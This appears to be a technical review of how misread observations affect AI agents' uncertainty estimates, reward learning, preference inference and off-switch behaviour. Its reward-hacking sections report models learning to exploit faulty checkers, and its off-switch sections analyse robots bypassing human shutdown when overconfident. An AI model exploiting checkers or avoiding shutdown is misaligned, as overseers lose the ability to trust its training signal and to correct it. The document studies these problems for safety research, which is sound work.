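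On ALFWorld, the number of steps taken predicted success better than the agents' own forecasts did, as measured by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen success a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A forecast based only on step count scored 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama, while the agents' own forecasts scored 0.533 and 0.293. Llama therefore tended to be more confident in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, however, Gemini's own forecasts ranked its runs better than the step count did.

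Warnings also need to come early. When Qwen made its first error on ALFWorld, about a third of the way through the run, its stated confidence in that action averaged 86%. In 60% of these runs, it later got back to where it had been before the error, but only 10% of them succeeded. The figures imply a success rate of about 78% for runs without an error. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to steps wasted on undoing the error, although errors may also be more common on harder tasks.

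### Carrying doubt from one step to the next

Several methods try to estimate how much uncertainty a step inherits from earlier ones. UProp, which Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, introduced, does this by sampling:

1. Sample ten possible decisions from the model at the current step.
2. Pick one at random, carry it out and continue in the same way until the task ends.
3. Repeat the whole run ten times.
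4. At each step, measure how unpredictable the decision is given the history. Add a term for each earlier step, which is larger if the alternatives there differed more from the decision carried out.
5. Add up the results, adjust for the length of the run and average over the ten runs.

Across five models, all since superseded, UProp's average AUROC on Linux tasks was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best alternative. On questions that required several Wikipedia searches, it was 0.628, compared with 0.593. When Duan and colleagues removed the inherited part from UProp, its scores on the Linux tasks fell by 4.4 to 6.7 percentage points. That drop probably overstates the value of the inherited part, because the best alternative on those tasks used the same measure of unpredictability without any inherited part and scored only 2.3 points lower than UProp.

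Repeating a run also takes a lot of resources and is sometimes impossible. Lin and colleagues note that if a run sends a message or deletes a file, repeating it changes the environment.

Holistic Trajectory Calibration needs only one run but has to learn from earlier runs with known results. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, calculate 48 features from the probabilities that a model assigns to the words it writes. They include changes in confidence between steps, fluctuations within a step, confidence in the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A logistic regression turns these features into a probability of success. The table shows its calibration error on factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE):

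| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| Word probabilities in last step, rescaled | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0.436 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |

On SimpleQA, rescaling the last step's probabilities calibrated confidence almost as well as the full method did, but the full method was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.752 against 0.698). On HLE, the full method had a very small calibration error but an AUROC of only 0.644.

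In Agentic Uncertainty Quantification, a method from Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, the agent writes down its confidence and the reason for any doubt at every step, and both stay in its history. If its confidence is below a threshold, it generates three new proposals that must address the stated doubt, and chooses among them based on their confidence and agreement. If that doesn't help, it rereads its full history.

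The method raised the success rate from 63.6% to 74.3% on ALFWorld and from 29.3% to 42.9% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Keeping the doubts in the history without the extra proposals raised it to only 65.7% and 31.4%, so most of the gain came from the extra proposals. Of all ALFWorld tasks, the method solved 14.3% that the ordinary agent had failed, but failed 3.6% that the ordinary agent had solved.

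Thinking again can also produce false confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that rethinking often raised the agent's confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones. Successful runs already had high confidence, which left less room for an increase, but in some of the failures the agent's further reasoning had made it confident in a bad plan.

### When agents pass errors to each other

In a system of several agents, one agent's output becomes another's input. PropUQ-MAS, from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, calculates each agent's risk of error from its own risk and the risks of the agents it listened to:

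risk = 1 − (1 − own risk) × product over senders of (1 − acceptance × sender's risk)

Acceptance is the receiving agent's own report of how far it relied on a message. In one example, three agents worked out how many hours each of four painters had spent on a house. Two of them wrongly divided the hours by four. They had risks of 0.20 and 0.30, and the agent writing the final answer accepted both with a score of 0.90. The agent that was right had a risk of 0.05 and an acceptance of 0.30. The final agent put its own risk at 0.10, but the formula gives:

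1 − 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985 = 0.47

The final answer was indeed wrong.

When a sender was wrong, receivers repeated its error in 5% of the cases with the lowest acceptance scores and 97% of those with the highest. Across the main tests, PropUQ-MAS raised the AUROC for final answers by a median of 7% compared with the final agent's own uncertainty, but lowered it in a few cases.

The formula assumes that errors from different senders are independent. Suppose two agents read the same blurred invoice, each with a 20% risk of error, and a third fully accepts both answers without adding errors of its own. The formula gives the third agent a 36% risk of error, but the true risk is 20% if the blur always misleads both readers or neither. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that messages may not act independently.

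The formula also cannot represent the danger of rejecting good information. In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) therefore learn two effects for every exchange, one for a correct sender and one for a wrong sender. They average the two, weighted by the sender's risk, and add the result to the receiver's log-odds of error.

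For example, suppose a receiver with a 30% risk rejects a message. Rejecting it adds 2 to the log-odds of the receiver's risk if the sender was right and subtracts 1 if the sender was wrong. The receiver's risk then rises to 63% if the sender's risk is 20%, but falls to 22% if the sender's risk is 80%.

This method, IE-Prop, raised the AUROC for the final agent by about 0.05 on average over the baseline. It needs labelled runs for training, and it can only score an exchange after the receiver has answered. PropUQ-MAS did better than IE-Prop in some settings. For example, it scored 0.783 against IE-Prop's 0.723 on school maths problems with the largest model, a chain of agents and one measure of uncertainty.

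Agreement between agents can be as misleading as repeated alarms. Lin and colleagues explain that any number of votes with perfectly correlated errors are together worth only one vote. They describe a method that tests whether an agent would have voted differently without seeing the others' messages and, if so, gives its vote less weight.

### Misread screens and files

These experiments say much more about errors of reasoning than about errors of perception:

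| Experiment | What the agents worked with | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' runs | Wikipedia text, question chains, simulated household | wrong answers and wrong actions |
| UProp | Linux commands, Wikipedia text | unstable decisions; the theory leaves out misreading |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | questions answered with tools | any error that changes the final result, including tool errors |
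| Agentic Uncertainty Quantification | simulated household, shopping site, web research | any error that changes the final result, including misread pages |
| PropUQ-MAS | maths, medical questions, program code | reasoning errors |
| IE-Prop | maths, medical and general questions in text | reasoning errors |

WebShop comes closest to testing for misreading, because Zhang, Choubey and colleagues chose it for its noisy observations. But a score based on final success doesn't show whether the agent misread a product page or understood it and chose badly. Lin and colleagues make the same distinction for agents that operate a computer from screenshots, which can be unsure whether they have found the right button or whether pressing it is the right action. They found few studies of such agents, but describe one benchmark that tests uncertainty methods on them. They also describe work on robots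 that navigate by camera, in which the pattern of uncertainty over time signalled that a robot was about to get stuck or wander off course.

Methods that rely on disagreement are likely to miss a consistent misreading. If an agent reads 1,450 as 1,150 every time, all ten of UProp's samples will agree on the wrong amount. Looking at the screenshot again may not help, for the same reason that a second image of the coat doesn't help the robot. The agent could instead compare the amount with the text in the invoice file, or check whether the listed items add up to it. To test whether an agent's confidence responds to misreadings, engineers could change a known share of the numbers it receives and record its confidence at every later step.

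## Learning a goal from misread rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns what to achieve from its rewards. Each reward is a reading of the true state, in this case whether the attempt succeeded, and the sensor or program that assigns it may be wrong. These errors can teach the agent the wrong goal, not just cause one bad action as a misread aisle can.

### A reward that is right on average

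Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 when a camera reports that it has put a parcel on the right shelf, and 0 otherwise. The camera misses 30% of true successes and reports a success after 10% of failures. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) adapts misclassification correction to this problem. It replaces each observed reward with a surrogate reward whose average equals the true reward.

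Let a be the credit for an observed success and b the credit for an observed failure. Then:

after a true success: 0.7a + 0.3b = 1

after a true failure: 0.1a + 0.9b = 0

The second equation gives b = −a/9, and putting this into the first gives a = 1.5 and b = −0.167. The robot should therefore credit itself with 1.5 for an observed success and subtract 0.167 for an observed failure. For rewards of 0 and 1, the general formula is:

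surrogate reward = (observed reward − false-reward rate) / J

The Youden index, J, is 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6. The surrogate reward applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to a single reward instead of an alarm rate. With more than two reward levels, multiplying the inverse of the confusion matrix by the list of true reward values gives the surrogate rewards.

Surrogate rewards have more variance than true rewards. If the robot succeeds half the time, its true rewards have a variance of 0.25 and its surrogate rewards have a variance of 0.67, so it needs 2.7 times as many attempts to measure its success rate equally well. For a form of Q-learning, Wang and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/J², a factor of 2.8 here. They suggest mixing surrogate and raw rewards when the variance is too high, but this brings back some of the bias.

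Sometimes the correction doesn't change the robot's choice. If one grip succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%, the camera reports 58% and 46%, so the better grip still looks better and only the robot's action confidence is wrong. The correction matters more when episodes vary in length. Suppose an episode ends when the robot shelves the parcel or after ten failures. Shelving it at once earns an average observed reward of 0.7, but failing ten times earns 10 × 0.1 = 1.0, so an uncorrected robot would learn to fail. With surrogate rewards, the average is 1 for shelving the parcel at once and 0 for failing ten times.

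### Results in simple games

Wang and colleagues tested their method on CartPole, a game in which the agent earns 1 point for every step it keeps a pole upright, up to 200. They randomly changed some rewards to −1. At a noise level of 0.7, an agent trained by deep Q-learning scored 17 with the noisy rewards and 186 with the method's surrogate rewards. Once more than half the rewards are negative, each extra step lowers the observed total on average, so an agent without the correction maximizes that total by letting the pole fall.

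The agent can also estimate the confusion matrix without knowing any true rewards. It groups the rewards it has received for the same action in the same state, treats the most common one as the truth, and counts how often the rewards differ from it. On CartPole this worked about as well as knowing the matrix, with a score of 189. On five Atari games with a noise level of 0.3, surrogate rewards based on the estimated matrix raised scores by an average of 81%, although the Seaquest score fell from 409 to 262.

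This way of estimating the matrix works only if an action in a given state always has the same true reward. Like repeated readings, it also can't reveal an error that is the same every time, such as a false success report caused by a shiny shelf.

### Why J scales the learning signal

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The checker may compare a final answer with an answer key or run the model's code against tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects the correct answer 12/36 because the key lists 1/3.

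A common training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times. It then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. A correct answer receives an average reward of 1 minus the missed-success rate, and a wrong one receives the false-reward rate. The difference between these averages is J. Subtracting the group average removes whatever reward all answers have in common, so only J separates right answers from wrong ones.

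*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports typical error rates on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. A rule-based checker missed 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model acting as the checker missed 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was 0.50.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that after GRPO divides the observed rewards by their standard deviation σ, the average gap between right and wrong answers is J/σ. If a checker has the same error rates as the robot's camera and the model is right half the time, the gap is 0.6/0.49 = 1.22, compared with 1/0.5 = 2 for a perfect checker. The model therefore learns about 61% as fast as with a perfect checker. When it is right 90% of the time, it learns only 38% as fast.

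According to this theory, a model keeps improving as long as J is positive, however slowly. At J = 0 it learns nothing, and below 0 it gets worse. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the test results. Before training, it solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. These are the averages of five runs after 1,410 training steps:

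| J | False-reward rate | Missed-success rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

False rewards did more harm than missed successes at the same J, probably because they add a lot of variance when most answers are wrong. At the start, when only about 13% of answers are right, the formula gives a J/σ of 1.56 with missed successes and 0.68 with false rewards.

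The theory also predicts that noise affects the speed of learning but not the final accuracy. The evidence for this is weaker, because the noisy runs were still behind when training ended. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction on school maths problems with two smaller Qwen2.5 models, and the gap persisted even when the models generated many more answers per question. Rad and colleagues show that if training penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point, as many developers do, accuracy settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training can't close the gap.

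### Backward and forward correction

Cai and colleagues applied two corrections to this kind of training. One of them, backward correction, uses the surrogate reward, so it needs both error rates and is unstable when J is near 0.

Forward correction needs only the missed-success rate. It weights the training update so that correct answers have no effect on average and wrong ones become less likely. If the checker misses 30% of correct answers, a weight of 0.3 for an accepted answer and −0.7 for a rejected one achieves this:

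correct answer: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) = 0

wrong answer: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = −0.6

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so making wrong answers less likely makes correct ones more likely. The false-reward rate affects only the second result, which is −J. A different rate would change the size of the update but not its direction, so the developers don't need to know the rate.

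Either correction must come after GRPO has calculated the advantages. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1.5 and −0.167 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

To estimate the missed-success rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that when a checker rejected correct answers because of their format, forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the two corrections added only 1.2 to 2.8 points. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) estimate both error rates from labelled answers and report gains of up to 6.7 points on maths.

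The theory predicts small gains. If the error rates are the same for every answer, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average, and a correction mainly changes its size.

### How much random error a model can tolerate

Some models learn well from very noisy rewards. *The Climb Carves Wisdom* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which leaves a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without flips. It didn't learn when half the rewards were flipped, which leaves a J of 0.

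J does not fully predict the outcome. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. The distribution of errors also matters. In experiments by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, flipping every reward in up to 15% of answer groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of normal, but flipping the rewards for 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Their training omitted clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

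Many of these results may also depend more on the model than on the rewards. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on completely random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. One possible reason is that Qwen's training data included the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. A developer using a different model should therefore not count on the same tolerance for wrong rewards.

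### When a model finds a response that is always rewarded

Random errors don't favour any particular response. Errors that depend on the response can be much more harmful, because training makes whatever earns a reward more common.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding specific faults to a reliable checker for arithmetic tasks. With the normal checker, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted responses containing the keyword "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When the keyword was "Certainly" at the start of a response, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The damage depended on how much extra reward the keyword brought and how often the model used it before training. The model didn't learn to use a keyword that worked only half the time, because it brought too little extra reward.

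In another test, the checker accepted answers that were close to correct. The false-reward rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so there was little left to learn from. Accuracy stalled but didn't collapse, because getting close to the correct answer still requires arithmetic.

Ordinary checkers have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report that training against one language-model judge led a model to output "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that inserting empty characters or garbled text easily fooled checkers that generate text. Checkers that only classify answers were more robust. In their training experiments, a model learned to exploit a text-generating checker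 but not a classifying one.

A fault in the checker doesn't always lead to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied programming tests that repeatedly accept the same wrong programs. These tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.2 points, and the false rewards did not become more common over 800 steps. Unlike "python", which works on every task, a wrong program that passes one task's tests is probably of little use on others.

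### Answer keys with the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined a different kind of error by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 maths problems whose answer keys contained wrong answers the same model had given earlier. Similar answer keys had been used before, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, and removed them.

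After training on only wrong answer keys, the model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three groups of maths tests than after training on correct ones, and no better than a model rewarded only for formatting its answers properly. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct keys, because it could easily repeat its old mistakes. Its answers also became less varied, so the model grew more certain of what to do while learning the wrong thing.

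Zhu and Kang then made half of the keys wrong and tested five improved training methods, including forward correction, for which they supplied the true noise rates. None gained more than 2 points over ordinary GRPO on all the tests, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct keys.

Forward correction can fail even with the right error rates, because it treats errors as random when they are the same every time a question comes up. Suppose half of the questions have wrong keys, and the model does equally well on both halves. The checker then misses half of all correct answers, so forward correction gives accepted answers a weight of 0.5 and rejected ones −0.5. Correct answers have an average weight of 0 over all the questions, as intended. But on a question with a wrong key, every correct answer gets −0.5 and the wrong answer in the key gets +0.5.

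This can't be the whole explanation, because Lv and colleagues also flipped rewards by question, and their model learned well. But flipping a question's rewards encourages every wrong answer to it, while a wrong key encourages one mistake that the model already tends to make. Similar mistakes on other questions may then reinforce each other. The drops in score were also closer than the papers' differing conclusions suggest. On MATH-500, Lv and colleagues' model scored about 4 points lower when rewards were flipped for 40% of the questions, and Zhu and Kang's model scored a little over 3 points lower when half of the keys were wrong.

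Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions from BIRD, a data set for training models to write database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original version than on the corrected one. Only correcting the answer keys worked. Forward correction didn't reliably help, and it made one model significantly worse.

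### Why a fixed confusion matrix stops working

The error rates in a confusion matrix no longer apply if the agent starts to behave differently. Suppose the warehouse robot discovers that leaving a parcel on the edge of a shelf always makes the camera record a success. Each of these failures earns a surrogate reward of 1.5, while a true success earns 1.0 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to fail in this new way, even though the correction was right on average for its old failures.

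Measuring the error rates again doesn't solve this. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also accepts any answer that opens with a certain phrase. The model uses the phrase in 1% of its answers, all of them wrong, and gets 40% of its other answers right. Training then raises the use of the phrase to 90%:

| | Phrase in 1% of answers | Phrase in 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 40.6% | 94% |
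| Answers actually correct | 39.6% | 4% |
| False-reward rate | 1.7% | 93.8% |
| J | 0.98 | 0.06 |

With the old error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction puts the model's accuracy at 94%. With the new ones, it gives the correct figure of 4%, but it also gives the model an even stronger incentive to use the phrase. The new surrogate rewards are 1 for an accepted answer and −15 for a rejected one, so an answer with the phrase always earns 1, while an honest attempt earns an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−15) = −8.6. Forward correction also favours the phrase, with an average weight of 0 compared with −0.6 for an honest attempt.

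When the robot chose its braking mode from a misread weight, its choice affected only which errors entered each mode's records. Here, training changes how often the checker is wrong, and J stays positive throughout.

Some direct evidence suggests that error rates shift in this way. Gupta and Joshi report that when a weak judge graded medical answers during training, the share of newly credited points that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, the share showed no such trend. They recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted measure of success alongside the reward.

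Developers can also replace the checker's verdict with a trusted one on some training steps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, when this was done every 10 steps, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing collapse required a trusted verdict every 2 steps, and even then the model kept producing the keyword. Developers can also retrain the checker on the responses that fooled it. For one judge that Gupta and Joshi describe, this prevented all eight collapses caused by false rewards, but a new search then found other phrases that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

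## Inferring what people want from misread behaviour

An agent can also learn its goals by watching what people choose to do. If it misreads their choices, it may become sure of the wrong goal. It then has less reason to ask people what they want or to let them stop it.

### A preference that looks weaker than it is

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for the reward that best explains it. Many methods assume that people usually choose the better option and make fewer mistakes when the difference in value is large. For a choice between tea and coffee, a common version of this assumption is:

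log-odds of choosing tea = (value of tea − value of coffee) / carelessness

Suppose a person picks tea 90% of the time, so the log-odds are ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. A household robot watching through a camera misreads each choice 20% of the time, so it sees tea in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases and infers log-odds of 1.05. After 1,000 observations, its 95% interval runs from about 0.90 to 1.19. As with the attenuated slope for stopping distance, the robot is confident of a value that is much too low.

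This robot would still serve tea, but it would underestimate how much effort to make when the tea runs out. Lopsided errors can even reverse the preference it infers. If the robot misread half the cups of tea as coffee but never misread coffee as tea, it would see tea 45% of the time and conclude that the person slightly prefers coffee.

If the engineers know the robot's confusion matrix, they can correct the estimate. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.90, which restores the log-odds of 2.20, with an interval of roughly 1.7 to 2.7. But if the engineers wrongly believed that the robot misread 25% of choices, they would calculate that the person picks tea 98% of the time, with log-odds of 3.9. They could check the error rate by sometimes asking the person what was in the cup.

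### Misread movements

For continuous movements, engineers call the problem inverse optimal control. Suppose a person pushing a cart balances speed against effort by minimising this cost:

weight on speed × (speed − 2)² + speed²

If the weight is 1, the best speed is 1 metre per second. At the best speed, a small change in either direction no longer lowers the cost, so:

weight × (speed − 2) + speed = 0

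One way to infer the weight is to put every measured speed into this equation and use least squares to find the weight that brings the left-hand side closest to zero. If the measurements have classical error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate settles at 0.6 instead of 1, and taking more measurements doesn't correct it. A robot that used this weight would push the cart at 0.75 metres per second.

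In *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem*, Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2023) attribute this bias to using measured movements as inputs to the regression. They treat the ideal movement as an unknown and estimate it together with the weights. If they know the type of error distribution, they use a Bayesian method. Otherwise they use total least squares, which minimises the adjustments needed to make the measured movements optimal for some set of weights. For the cart, that amounts to averaging the speeds before estimating the weight, which gives 1 metre per second and the correct weight of 1.

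For linear systems with quadratic costs, the estimates provably approach the true weights if the errors average zero. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) addresses the harder nonlinear case. If the person always pushes more slowly when the robot is watching, the errors don't average zero, so averaging doesn't remove them and the proof doesn't apply.

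### Averaging over what may have happened

When behaviour consists of separate choices, the robot can treat each true choice as hidden. For the tea drinker, it would proceed as follows:

1. Start with a guess, such as a 50% chance of tea each time.
2. For each reading, calculate the probability that the person really took tea. With this guess, it is 80% after a reading of "tea" and 20% after "coffee".
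3. Average these probabilities over all the readings, which gives 64%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new figure.

The estimate rises to 73%, then 78%, and eventually reaches 90%. This method, expectation-maximisation, needs the same error rates as the Rogan-Gladen correction.

Replacing each reading with the most likely choice doesn't work. If the robot relies on the camera alone, the most likely choice is always the one it saw, so the estimate stays at 74%. If it also takes into account that the person picks tea 90% of the time, there is a 69% chance that the person chose tea when the camera reads "coffee". The robot would then relabel every "coffee" reading as tea and conclude that the person never wants coffee.

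*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) applies this averaging to whole sequences of actions. In the main experiment, a small robot, the intruder, had to reach a goal without being seen by another robot that patrolled a hallway. The intruder hid in a room where it could rarely see the patroller but could hear it. The loudness of the sound showed how far away the patroller was, and whether the sound grew louder or quieter showed which way the patroller was moving.

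The intruder considered a random sample of the routes the patroller might have taken, since there were too many to list. It weighted each route by how well it fitted the sounds and how likely a patroller with the currently estimated goals would be to take it. It then adjusted the estimated goals until a patroller with those goals would, on average, move forward and turn around as much as in the weighted routes, and repeated the process.

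The intruder made ten attempts of up to 30 minutes with each method. It succeeded seven times when it averaged over routes, four times when it used the most likely position and action at each moment, and once when it set off at a random time. Ten attempts are too few to establish that averaging beats the second method, because a gap this large in favour of averaging would occur about 18% of the time if the two were equally good. Simulations also favoured averaging as the noise increased.

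*Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (Suresh and Doshi, 2021) also covers moments when the robot sees nothing. A robot arm watched 12 demonstrations of a person sorting onions on a conveyor belt and throwing blemished ones into a bin. In each demonstration, someone walking past the camera hid about four steps on average, and changing light and recognition errors made roughly 30% of the robot's readings wrong. The method summed over everything that could have happened in the hidden steps and over the possible true states behind the noisy readings.

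The arm then sorted 50 artificial onions using what it had learned:

| | New method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions put in the bin | 23 of 30 | 16 of 25 |
| Good onions put in the bin | 2 of 20 | 10 of 25 |
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.615 |
| Recall | 0.767 | 0.64 |

Precision is the share of binned onions that were blemished, and recall is the share of blemished onions that the arm binned. The new method also learned more than ten times faster. But Suresh and Doshi gave both methods the same description of the camera's errors, so the table compares two ways of using that description and doesn't show how much the description itself helped. Some sorting mistakes may have come from the arm misjudging onions during the test.

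Both studies assume that the demonstrator perceives the situation perfectly. If the worker had missed blemishes in poor light, the arm could have inferred that blemished onions were acceptable. Even an accurate description of the arm's own camera would not correct this inference, because the perception error was the worker's.

### Why uncertainty makes it worth asking

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed that a robot that is unsure what someone wants has a reason to let that person stop it. In their game, the robot's only aim is to benefit a human, but it doesn't know how much a planned action is worth to her. It has three options:

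- act at once, bypassing its off switch
- propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off
- switch itself off, which has a value of 0

A human who knows the action's value and chooses rationally will block it only if it would do harm. For a robot that would otherwise act, the value of deferring to her is therefore:

gain = chance that the action is harmful × average harm when it is

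This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that harm is possible.

Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to tidy a desk. It expects tidying to save the owner an hour on average, but it may misplace something important. If its belief is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 hours, there is a 31% chance that tidying does harm, with an average loss of 1.28 hours when it does. Deferring to the owner then gains an average of 0.40 hours, or 24 minutes. If the standard deviation is only 0.5 hours, the chance of harm is 2.3% and the average gain from deferring is 0.004 hours, about 15 seconds. If asking takes a minute of the owner's time, the robot should ask in the first case but not in the second.

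The owner loses out when the robot underestimates its uncertainty. Suppose it estimates the value of tidying from 16 observations of the owner, each with an error of 2 hours. If it treats those errors as independent, it calculates a standard deviation of 2 / √16 = 0.5 hours. But if one misunderstanding affected all 16 observations, the correct standard deviation is still 2 hours. Relying on the smaller figure, the robot stops asking, and its owner loses an average of 23 minutes each time, even after counting the minute saved by not asking.

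An agent can also ignore its uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices by a simulated person. The robot never deferred to the person when it kept only a single best estimate of their values, as an ordinary neural network does, but it sometimes deferred when it used any of three methods that represented uncertainty. The three methods led to similar decisions, so even a rough estimate of uncertainty was much better than none.

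### When the human makes mistakes

Real people sometimes stop a good action or allow a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can determine the right action and the toddler can't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

The next table shows how many hours the desk robot gains by deferring when the owner's judgement of the action's value has a normally distributed error. The figures leave out the burden of asking.

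| Standard deviation of owner's error | Robot's standard deviation is 2 | Robot's standard deviation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | +0.004 |
| 1 | +0.32 | −0.13 |
| 2 | +0.17 | −0.27 |
| 4 | −0.06 | −0.38 |

A robot that wrongly believes the standard deviation is the smaller one will refuse to defer even to an owner with fairly good judgement, and even if asking takes no time. Exaggerating the robot's uncertainty is also risky. If the correct standard deviation is 0.5 but the robot believes it is 2, and the owner's error is 2, the robot will expect to gain 0.17 hours by deferring but will lose 0.27. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise conclude that overconfident agents will be hard to correct and underconfident ones will be ineffective.

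Misreading people's behaviour can also make them look more careless than they are. Suppose the robot has been told how much its owner prefers tea, so it attributes every apparent choice of coffee to carelessness. If the owner picks tea 90% of the time but the robot perceives 74%, the owner's error appears twice as large under the table's model of human error. If the robot assumes that the owner is just as careless about the desk, it mistakes an actual error of 2 for 4, and the calculated gain falls from +0.17 to −0.06. The robot then stops deferring even though its belief about the desk is correct.

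*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the model to any belief and any pattern of human mistakes. If the owner's answer is equally likely to be right whether tidying would help or harm, this approach implies that the robot should ask when answers are right more than 78% of the time. With the falsely small standard deviation, the threshold would be 99.6%. Even if the owner is always right, a robot that mishears a quarter of the answers receives the right answer only 75% of the time, so acting without asking has the higher expected value.

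### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, an AI assistant has code for deleting files from a person's computer. The assistant can see whether the code is legacy or modern, but only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the values of running the code:

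| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person doesn't know which kind of code it has. Her best choice is to refuse on version 1.0, where agreeing gives an average of −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it gives +2. The average result over all four combinations is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

In the best plan, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Part of the benefit is that the person knows the assistant asks only about modern code, so they can infer from the question that the code is modern.

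The assistant's beliefs in this example are exactly right. It knows that each version has a 50% chance, and it reads the code correctly. It bypasses the person because neither the assistant nor the person has all the relevant information, so better calibration would not remove its incentive to avoid shutdown.

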